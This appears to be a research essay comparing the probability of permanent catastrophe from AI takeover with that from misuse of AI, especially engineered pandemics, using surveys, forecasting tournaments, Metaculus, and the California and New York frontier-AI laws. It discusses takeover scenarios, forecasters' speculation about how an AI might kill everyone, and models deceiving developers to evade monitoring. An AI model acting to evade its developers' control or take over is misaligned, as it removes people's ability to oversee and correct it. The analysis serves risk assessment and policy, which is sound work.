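Rodriguez's estimates put d between 1% and 10% after a collapse that kills 90% of people, and at roughly 11% to 30% after one that kills 99.99%. There is no comparable estimate of f, but Rodriguez and MacAskill seem to think it is small. If f were 5%, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of a permanent outcome would be about 6% to 15% with 90% dead and 15% to 34% with 99.99% dead.

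These values of d are judgments. Rodriguez describes her work as a first step, and reports spending at most ten hours on any one topic and only about one on whether scattered groups would find each other. Some readers thought her estimates too high, and one pointed out that 800 million survivors would match the world's population in about 1750 and have far better crops. The figures for population growth, the ancestry of Ashkenazi Jews and the natural extinction rate rest on data, but the data come from people who had not just lived through a worldwide collapse. Estimates of how long rebuilding would take combine some history with a lot of guesswork.

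Rodriguez's figures also provide a check on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that an attack killing 5 billion people would have a one in ten chance of eventually causing extinction. Such an attack would now kill about 61% of humanity, so it falls between her 50% and 90% cases. Their assumption is therefore at or above the top of her range of estimates, although it also allowed for slower routes to extinction than hers did.

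Suppose that misuse has a 10% chance of killing 90% of humanity by 2070 and that civilization then collapses. If f, the chance that survivors never rebuild, is 5%, the chance of a permanent outcome through misuse is 0.6% to 1.5%, well below Carlsmith's original 5.1% for takeover. To match his figure, the collapse would need a 51% chance of leading to a permanent outcome. On Rodriguez's account, extinction becomes that likely only when the catastrophe leaves fewer than about 80,000 people alive, and perhaps as few as 8,000. Otherwise, the chance of never rebuilding would have to be about 46%, even if d, the chance of extinction after the collapse, were 10%.

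## Surveys that ask about deaths and extinction separately

Rodriguez arrived at her continuation probabilities by argument. A quicker method is to ask people how likely something is to kill a large part of humanity and how likely it is to kill everyone, then divide the second answer by the first. Researchers and a forecasting website have collected such answers for AI and engineered pathogens.

These two causes only roughly match takeover and misuse. An engineered pathogen might come from a terrorist group, a state weapons programme or a laboratory accident, with or without help from AI. The AI questions are about deaths, so a takeover that kills nobody doesn't count, while an attack by people using AI-controlled weapons might.

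### The 2008 conference survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, held a conference for people whom the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) calls leading experts on different global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' best guesses about disasters before 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their 2% for engineered pandemics from this survey, in which participants also estimated the chance of smaller death tolls.

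The median answers for superintelligent AI were 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for extinction. The medians for the single biggest engineered pandemic were 30%, 10% and 2%. By these medians, the pandemic is three times as likely as AI to kill at least a million people and twice as likely to kill at least a billion, but AI is two and a half times as likely to cause extinction. The ranking reverses at extinction, as it did in the invented example in the first section.

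The matching 5% figures for AI suggest that participants expected an AI that killed a billion people to go on and kill everyone. They didn't expect this of other causes. Participants gave nuclear war the same 30% and 10% as an engineered pandemic but only a 1% chance of causing extinction. They gave a natural pandemic a 5% chance of killing a billion people and a 0.05% chance of killing everyone.

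Participants estimated the total killed by AI but only the number killed in the single biggest engineered pandemic, so several smaller pandemics that together killed a billion people would not count. This understates the pandemic's lead over AI at the lower death tolls. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although they note that some people may have meant zero. If people who thought extinction impossible tended to leave the extinction question blank, the extinction medians are too high. The report doesn't give the number of respondents.

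### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields, made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

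In results published by the institute and Rose Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction by then. Among about 30 AI experts, the median estimates were 12% and 3%.

The institute handled the pathogen questions differently because it feared that written arguments might contain dangerous ideas. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants answered them in separate surveys before and after the tournament and gave no reasons. In the later survey, the superforecasters' median forecasts for engineered pathogens were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. The biorisk experts' medians were 3% and 1%, but only seven of them answered.

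In this tournament, the superforecasters thought AI was 2.7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe and 38 times as likely to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was four times as likely to cause a catastrophe and three times as likely to cause extinction. A reader who compared the superforecasters' estimates for AI extinction (0.38%) and a pathogen catastrophe (0.8%) would wrongly conclude that pathogens were about twice as dangerous. The same mismatched comparison of the experts' estimates gives a tie at 3%.

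The superforecasters did rank AI and nuclear weapons in opposite orders for catastrophe and extinction. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, nearly twice their figure for AI, but a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

Many forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, and the teams' written arguments about AI help explain why. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted groups include about ten thousand people, twice the number needed to avoid extinction under the tournament's definition. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

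Forecasters on the other side described ways everyone could die without being hunted. An AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, cool the planet to suit its computers, or fight other AI systems in a war that killed humanity as a by-product. These arguments resemble the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND.

### Metaculus's chain of questions

The forecasting website Metaculus combines predictions that anyone can submit. In 2018, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu developed a series of questions for it about global catastrophes. The series defines a catastrophe as an event that reduces the human population by at least 10% within five years, and a near-extinction as a catastrophe that goes on to reduce it by at least 95% within 25 years. A 95% loss today would leave about 410 million people alive, far more than the tournament's endpoint would.

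In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, people directly forecast the continuation probability, which is the chance that a catastrophe with a given cause, if it occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. In September 2026, the forecast for biological catastrophes was 7%, based on 166 people.

Forecasts on Besiroglu's AI question have fallen since about October 2024, when the median from 226 forecasters was 68%. Metaculus showed 45% in December 2024, with a range of 13% to 86%, and its list of questions showed 22% by August 2025.

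This one link can change the final figure considerably. In October 2024 forecasters also gave a 30% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 37% chance that AI would be responsible if one occurred. The chance of near-extinction from AI was then

0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68 = 7.5%.

With the 22% from August 2025 and the other two numbers unchanged, it would be 2.4%.

Metaculus also produces forecasts that give more weight to people with better track records. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Besiroglu lists these forecasts for September 2023. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 6.16% from AI and 1.52% from biotechnology, and the chance of near-extinction was 3.39% from AI and 0.07% from biotechnology. Both AI figures had roughly doubled since June 2022, when they were 3.06% and 1.56%, so the ratio between them had hardly changed.

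### What the ratios show

The table divides each extinction estimate by the corresponding catastrophe estimate. For the 2008 survey, it uses the estimate for a billion deaths (about 15% of people then alive) because that is closest to the 10% threshold in the other two sources.

| Source and group | Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction or near-extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, conference participants | AI | 5% | 5% | 100% |
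| 2008 survey, conference participants | Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Tournament, AI experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | Biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% | 4.6% |

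The AI ratio is five times the pathogen ratio in the 2008 survey, about 12 times on Metaculus and about 14 times among the superforecasters. All three groups think a catastrophe caused by AI is more likely to end in extinction than one caused by a pathogen, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' distinction between agency and vector risks would suggest, but they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is to end that way. The superforecasters assign most of their probability of an AI catastrophe to cases in which at least 5,000 people survive.

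The tournament's experts are the exception, with a slightly higher ratio for pathogens than for AI. But the two ratios come from different experts, and the pathogen ratio is based on seven answers.

For a single forecaster, the ratio equals the continuation probability as long as every extinction also counts as a catastrophe. This is nearly always true under these definitions, unless the population shrank to 5,000 so slowly that a tenth of humanity never died within any five-year period.

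The ratio of extinction to catastrophe estimates is harder to interpret for a group, because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 12% respectively. The median extinction estimate (1%) is 10% of the median catastrophe estimate (10%), but the three people's own ratios are 50%, 1% and 60%, with a median of 50%. Dividing the mean extinction estimate by the mean catastrophe estimate gives 41%, which is the average of the individual ratios weighted by each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

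Finding the median of the ratios requires each person's answers to both questions. Sandberg and Bostrom plot the individual answers to each question but don't link one person's answers across questions. The 100% for AI in the 2008 survey therefore doesn't prove that any participant thought extinction was certain to follow a billion deaths. Metaculus avoids this problem by asking for the conditional probability directly, but its AI forecast has still been unstable.

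The ratio also rises as the period lengthens. The superforecasters' ratio for AI is 1% for events by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, and the AI experts' ratios are 6%, 22% and 25%. Two likely reasons are that AI systems will be more capable later in the century and that a catastrophe just before the deadline may not have time to lead to extinction. The superforecasters would probably reject applying the 18% to a catastrophe in 2028.

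### Where experts and superforecasters disagree

The AI experts' estimate is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, so most of their disagreement about AI is over whether a catastrophe will happen at all. By contrast, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him mainly about the last two premises.

For engineered pathogens, the biorisk experts' estimate is 3.75 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 100 times theirs for extinction. Most of the disagreement is over whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. On an additional question in the main tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the median biorisk expert gave 10.25%. Dividing the catastrophe estimates by these figures suggests that an epidemic that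 kills 1% of humanity has a 20% chance of killing 10% according to the superforecasters and a 29% chance according to the experts. The groups differ much more on the implied chance that an epidemic that kills 10% would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, which is 1.25% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts.

Williams reports that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude between the tournament's two surveys, while their estimate of catastrophe changed much less. The ratio of their extinction estimate to their catastrophe estimate may therefore have been around 10% at the start. The experts' extinction estimate rose slightly, so the two groups were further apart on this question after months of discussion.

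The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. They expected 3.4 bioweapon attacks that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 2. But the experts' median forecast for attacks that kill more than 100,000 was zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 from states and 0.038 from other groups. The experts were more worried about extinction, yet they expected fewer very deadly attacks, at least in the first half of the period.

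Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen. In the second case, part of the experts' 1% belongs to the takeover chain. The AI experts could have counted the same event in their 3%, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

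### Questions that combine several outcomes

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, has asked about extinction and disempowerment as a single outcome. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the project asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of the respondents gave 5% or more.

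A researcher who sees a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment and no chance of extinction would give the same answer as one who sees a 5% chance of extinction and no other danger. The 5% is therefore only an upper limit on the median respondent's estimate of extinction. Comparing it with the 2008 survey's 2% for extinction from engineered pandemics would make AI look two and a half times as dangerous. The 2008 survey's own figures have the same ratio, but the agreement would mean very little. A closer match for AI Impacts' outcome is the 5.4% implied by Carlsmith's first five premises, because his disempowerment outcome also includes takeovers in which people die. A matching figure for misuse would have to cover both dictators who use AI to stay in power permanently and pandemics that kill everyone.

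Other wording choices also affect the result. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that, in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was framed. Respondents had to decide for themselves which other outcomes were as bad as extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers about AI and found little concern about an existential threat. The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

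Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are easier to compare because they cover the same outcome over the same hundred years. He gives a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and a 1 in 30 chance of one from engineered pandemics, which makes AI three times as likely to cause one. But these are one person's judgments, and without his estimates for smaller catastrophes, we can't calculate how likely he thinks those are to become existential. His 3 to 1 ratio is the same as that of the tournament's experts and close to the 2.5 to 1 ratio for extinction in the 2008 survey, but the superforecasters' ratio is 38 to 1.

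Putting Ord's figures in a table with other people's makes them harder to compare. Hadshar and the institute list his 10% for AI in the row for extinction, next to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Some of the gap is there because Ord also counts collapse and dystopia and allows twenty more years. Hadshar and the institute also put Carlsmith's estimate after premise 4, which they round to 14%, in the row for disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, although premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage and doesn't require any deaths. Their footnotes give these differences, but a reader who looks only at the rows would miss them.

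Press lists of "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's estimated chance of AI disaster, often have no such footnotes. Axios lists Elon Musk's estimate of about 20% beside Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which may or may not be permanent.

### How much the forecasts can support

The tournament's experts were probably more worried than others in their fields. The institute recruited some of them through organizations that work on existential risk. In a discussion of Williams's post, the institute's staff said they would expect people at an ordinary conference on global health security to be less concerned about catastrophe and extinction. Recruiting this way could have raised the experts' estimates for both outcomes, and perhaps raised those for extinction more, since they had spent time thinking about how everyone might die.

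Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other forecasters would say about the later years. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates, particularly for extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters gave AI a 1.82% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.088% chance of causing extinction, which makes extinction about 5% as likely as catastrophe. The top fifth of AI experts gave 3% and 0.24%, a ratio of 8%, but that group contained only five people. Skill at predicting other people's opinions may also have little to do with skill at predicting extinction. Hadshar and the institute add that superforecasters are a small social group who have talked to one another a lot, which could explain why they scored well.

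Based on the tournament's first known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so past accuracy has not settled who is right.

Metaculus users have weaker incentives on questions this distant. One user suggested, half joking, that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to care about the points if it happens. When Besiroglu's readers discussed whether people really do this, one replied that a user will almost certainly be dead or indifferent to points by 2100, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the reward.

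The three sources are not fully independent either. The background to Metaculus's biological question, as summarized in the entry for Besiroglu (2019), *Ragnarök Question Series*, cites the 2% from the 2008 survey. It also cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law estimate, but gives their annual chance of *extinction*, 0.0000014, as the chance of an attack that kills 5 billion people. It then puts the share of such attacks that would lead to extinction at one in ten. A forecaster who multiplied these last two numbers would count the one-in-ten chance twice and get an estimate of extinction risk ten times too low.

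The tournament's forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and AI has since advanced quickly. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, compared with the same people's estimate of 0.225% without that condition. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The survey did not include a matching question about catastrophe, so its results don't show whether earlier AGI would raise the continuation probability or only make a catastrophe more likely.

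Geoffrey Hinton, who has put his own p(doom) at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess", as Axios reports. Such guesses are particularly hard to check when the probability is as small as the superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens, since few people have much practice telling a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the right figure were ten times as high, their pathogen ratio would be 12.5%, still below their 18% for AI. A smaller change would reverse the experts' ordering. If the median biorisk expert had given extinction a 0.7% chance instead of 1%, the pathogen ratio would have been 23%, and AI would have had the higher ratio among experts too.

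## Laws and forecasts that count mass casualties

Nobody can yet check whose estimate of extinction risk is right. Lawmakers in California and New York set their threshold far below extinction, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. They apply it both to AI systems that escape control and to people who misuse them.

### One threshold for two kinds of danger

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers general-purpose AI models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death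 or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
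- evading the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons belongs to the misuse chain, and evading control belongs to the takeover chain. Autonomous crime could belong to either, depending on whether a person wanted the model to commit it. The same numbers apply throughout, so estimating the chance of each over the same period gives a matched comparison.

The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarizes it as 50 or more deaths, but an attack that killed five people and seriously injured 46 would also qualify. The casualties must come from a single incident, so ten separate incidents with ten victims each would not qualify. Under Carlsmith's fourth premise, damage from any number of incidents counts towards his trillion-dollar threshold, which is 1,000 times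 California's dollar threshold.

The law also excludes risks from information already available to people in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This mainly reduces the range of misuse cases the law covers. If a terrorist got from a chatbot only information available in a textbook, the resulting deaths would not count.

The threshold of 50 has no special scientific basis. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's RAISE Act also used 100 deaths when the governor first signed it in December 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced that definition with California's, including the figure of more than 50 dead or seriously injured. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the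 law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

California's incident-reporting rules treat loss of control and help with weapons differently. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes any death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Help with weapons is not listed separately. It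 becomes reportable when a catastrophic risk materializes, which on a natural reading requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. An attack that killed 30 people with a model's help would therefore seem not to be reportable, unless the attackers had stolen the model.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about these incidents every year. Reports of loss of control and reports of weapons help cover chains of events that stop at different points, so comparing the number of each could make loss of control look more common even if both were equally likely to cause 51 casualties.

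Companies may choose other thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and it allows them to use several tiers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has used a threshold of $100 billion for "severe harm", according to Righetti (2025) in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. That is 100 times California's property threshold and a tenth of Carlsmith's.

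### The case for counting casualties

Investigators can count the victims of an attack, date it and try to establish what an AI model contributed. They can then compare cases and learn which precautions worked. Nobody can study the permanence of a catastrophe this way, and a law that applied only once a catastrophe had proved irreversible would come too late to help anyone.

Insurers also need losses that they can price and survive. People already insure against incidents on the scale of 51 casualties or $1 billion of damage, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. This argument is weaker for a worldwide epidemic, in which many policyholders would claim at once.

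Regulators use the threshold to define which risks companies must look for before anything goes wrong. Large developers in California must assess catastrophic risks, publish their plans for managing them and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to failures such as missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. A court doesn't need to take a view on human extinction to decide whether a company published a document.

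There is also a moral argument for laws that count mass casualties. A disaster that kills a million people is terrible whether or not one accepts Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, so people who disagree completely about the value of the far future can still support the same law.

Casualty thresholds are open to the usual objection to an early endpoint, that it ignores whether people recover. A chemical attack with 60 victims passes California's threshold, and so does an incident with 60 victims in which AI systems begin a permanent takeover of the world. If the attack were ten times as likely, a regulator who ranked dangers by their chance of passing the threshold would rank the attack first, and hardly anyone would endorse that ranking on reflection.

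Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is a minimum and was not meant to rank severity. SB 53 does not tell developers to spend equally on every risk above the threshold, and a company can add higher tiers for worse outcomes. A violent takeover or a pandemic that threatened extinction would also injure more than 50 people long before the damage became permanent, so precautions that stop the early stages also protect against the later ones.

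This is a good defence of a law meant mainly to make companies assess and report dangers, but it is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget between misuse and takeover. Screening DNA orders may prevent an epidemic, but it does nothing to feed survivors or to regain control from an AI system. The defence also depends on the worst outcomes causing many casualties or great damage in a single incident, which a gradual or peaceful takeover might never do.

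### A forecast of epidemics in 2028

Researchers have used a higher casualty threshold to forecast misuse. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then said how their estimates would change in thirteen scenarios for the capabilities of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

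The experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from policy organizations. About 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance for the year, rising to 1.5% if an LLM could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting experiments.

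Most participants expected LLMs to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025. A later survey gives a reason to doubt that the experts' real estimate is now 1.5% a year. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whom the institute surveyed after it was approached in August 2025. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some respondents may not have known about o3's result, or they may have thought that answering questions about experiments was a poor guide to making a virus.

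The survey accompanied a randomized trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Among those with LLMs and internet access, 5.2% completed three core tasks related to making a virus, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. After seeing these results, the respondents who took a second survey lowered their median forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, they gave a median forecast of 0.7%.

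Responses varied widely around these medians. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. In that survey, "human-caused" epidemics also included those from laboratory accidents and did not have to involve AI, so the chance of an epidemic caused by deliberate misuse of AI must be lower than the chance respondents gave.

The original experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. With the same AI capability, their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

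### How many epidemics would have to become existential?

Forecasts like these can show what someone would have to believe about continuation for misuse to be a larger existential risk than takeover. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 1.5% in every year from 2026 to 2070, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of at least one in 44 years is

1 − 0.985<sup>44</sup> = 48.6%.

Carlsmith's original estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI takeover by 2070 is 5.1%. Assuming a 48.6% chance of at least one epidemic from misuse in those years, misuse is the larger existential risk only if the chance that such epidemics cause an existential catastrophe, given that at least one occurs, is above about 10.5% (5.1% divided by 48.6%).

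Some 44-year periods would contain several epidemics, each with its own chance of becoming existential. The break-even chance for a single epidemic, q, is therefore slightly lower. It solves

1 − (1 − 0.015 × q)<sup>44</sup> = 5.1%,

which gives about 8%. The table repeats both calculations for the other forecasts.

| Annual chance of an epidemic | Assumption behind it | Chance of at least one in 44 years | Break-even for the whole period | Break-even for each epidemic |
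|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Later survey, after the trial | 8.4% | 61% | 59% |
| 0.3% | Original baseline | 12.4% | 41% | 40% |
| 0.4% | AI helps novices, with safeguards | 16.2% | 32% | 30% |
| 1.5% | AI matches top virologists | 48.6% | 10.5% | 8% |

Even 8% is high for epidemics that may kill only a little over 100,000 people. Williams reports answers from biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament that imply roughly a one in ten chance of extinction once an epidemic has killed at least 1% of humanity. That is about 82 million people, some 800 times the threshold here. The experts' figures would put misuse ahead only if most epidemics that killed 100,000 people went on to kill tens of millions.

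Other assumptions can raise or lower the break-even point. If half of the epidemics were accidents, the annual chance of one from a deliberate attack would be 0.75%, and 16% of the deliberate epidemics would have to become existential. Replacing Carlsmith's 5.1% with 10% has almost the same effect, and his later estimate is above 10%. If the superforecasters' 1% for Carlsmith's scenario is used instead, only 1.5% of epidemics would have to become existential at the higher annual rate, or 7.6% at the baseline rate.

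The annual chance is also unlikely to stay constant for 44 years, and the experts forecast it only for 2028. If the annual chance were 1.5% for five years and then fell to 0.4% because governments and companies adopted safeguards, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 21%. The break-even for the whole period would rise from 10.5% to about 25%. More capable AI could raise the annual chance instead.

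If the annual chance of an epidemic is below 0.12%, the existential risk from epidemics is lower than a 5.1% takeover risk over 44 years, even if every epidemic is existential. At least a quarter of the respondents in the later survey gave estimates far below 0.12%. But this calculation covers only epidemics, and misuse could also cause an existential catastrophe in other ways.

### When the periods differ

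The 1.5% chance of a deadly epidemic in one study covers one year, while the 5.1% chance of takeover in another covers 44 years. Spread evenly over that period, 5.1% is a little under 0.12% a year, so an epidemic is about 13 times as likely as a takeover in any one year. Comparing the two percentages without adjusting for time would make takeover look more than three times as likely as an epidemic.

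That reader has also compared different outcomes. Measuring misuse over one year and takeover over 50 makes misuse look too small, while setting the threshold for misuse at 100,000 deaths makes it look too large. The two errors partly cancel, so the reader may be right that takeover is the larger existential risk, but without a good reason to think so.

A chance P over n years corresponds to a constant annual chance of

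1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/n</sup>.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies this method to forecasts from the 2022 tournament. A total chance of 3.65% over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 becomes about 0.05% a year, and a total of 30.1% over the same period becomes about 0.46% a year.

Multiplying the annual chance of an epidemic by the number of years reasonably approximates the chance of at least one when the result is small. Over 44 years, the 0.3% baseline gives 13.2%, close to the correct 12.4%, but an annual chance of 1.5% gives 66%, well above the correct 49%. The 0.66 is instead the average number of epidemics to expect in that period.

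The formula cannot show when the danger will come. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a hypothetical forecaster who thinks a pandemic is certain every year while present conditions last and impossible once they end, with a 90% chance each year that they will end. This forecaster would put the chance of a pandemic this year at 10%. Extending that 10% over 44 years gives a 99% chance of at least one pandemic. But if present conditions never return, the forecaster's own estimate for the 44 years is still only 10%, because a pandemic can happen in a later year only if those conditions last through this year, in which case there will already have been one.

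Carlsmith's 5.1% risk is also spread unevenly over time, since most of it falls after developers have deployed sufficiently capable systems. The average of 0.12% a year is useful for comparing totals but of very little use for estimating the risk in 2028. His estimate originally covered 49 years, from 2021 to 2070. If the risk were spread evenly, removing five years would lower it only to 4.6%.

### Counting deaths instead of events

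Expected deaths are the average number of deaths across all the ways a year might go. Unlike a threshold, they take the size of a disaster into account, but they still require no view about the far future.

Righetti estimates expected deaths a year from viruses that lone attackers or very small groups release. The model starts with the number of people who could make a suitable virus without being stopped, then estimates how many would try in a given year. In the model, about 20% of attacks grow into an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people in the central estimate. In the main AI scenario, another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics become able to synthesize a virus like influenza, and AI also helps attackers plan. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

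Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.6% and 8,000 deaths for the same scenario. Righetti also worked on the 2025 forecasting study, so its similar figures do not independently confirm his.

He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that such an AI system would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The actual loss would be zero in most years, but a single epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would cost about $21 trillion at the same value per death, far above the thresholds that OpenAI, California and Carlsmith use.

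Takeover looks much worse when one counts expected deaths than when one counts events. With a world population of 8.2 billion and a 0.12% annual chance of takeover, expected deaths would be about 9.8 million a year if every takeover killed everyone. They would equal Righetti's 14,000 if only one takeover in 700 killed everyone. If the superforecasters' 1% replaces Carlsmith's 5.1%, that fraction rises to about one in 130.

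Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, and the top of his range for the AI scenario is 305,000 expected deaths a year. To match that, about 3% of takeovers would have to kill everyone if Carlsmith's figure is right, or about 16% if the superforecasters' is. The comparison also leaves out biological attacks by governments and takeovers that kill only some people. Still, someone who cares only about people alive today and accepts Carlsmith's estimate could consistently worry more about takeover than about lone attackers if a few in every hundred takeovers would kill everyone.

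## AI takeover with few deaths

Researchers disagree about how many people an AI takeover would kill, and some estimates are low enough that takeover looks only somewhat worse than other dangers. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who researches how to align AI systems with human intentions, published separate probabilities for people dying and for people losing control to AI, partly because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast.

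### Christiano's estimates

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He meant a world governed by AI systems after people failed to build ones that share our values or care a lot about helping us. Of the 22 points, 15 come from systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that those AIs build later.

He then gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover and a 9% chance that most die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. Both estimates count only deaths within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most" means more than half.

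Christiano puts the probability of AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most humans die in other ways, such as war or terrorism, at 9%. The 22% includes takeovers that most humans survive. The probability of a takeover in which most humans die is 11%. Christiano asks readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and at that precision 11% and 9% are indistinguishable.

The 9% also covers more than misuse. A war that a government fights with AI weapons arguably counts as misuse, but an accident with some new technology does not. Christiano wouldn't describe all these deaths as "from AI", since AI may only have sped up the changes that led to them. If a third of the 9% has nothing to do with deliberate harm, the matched comparison becomes 11% to 6%.

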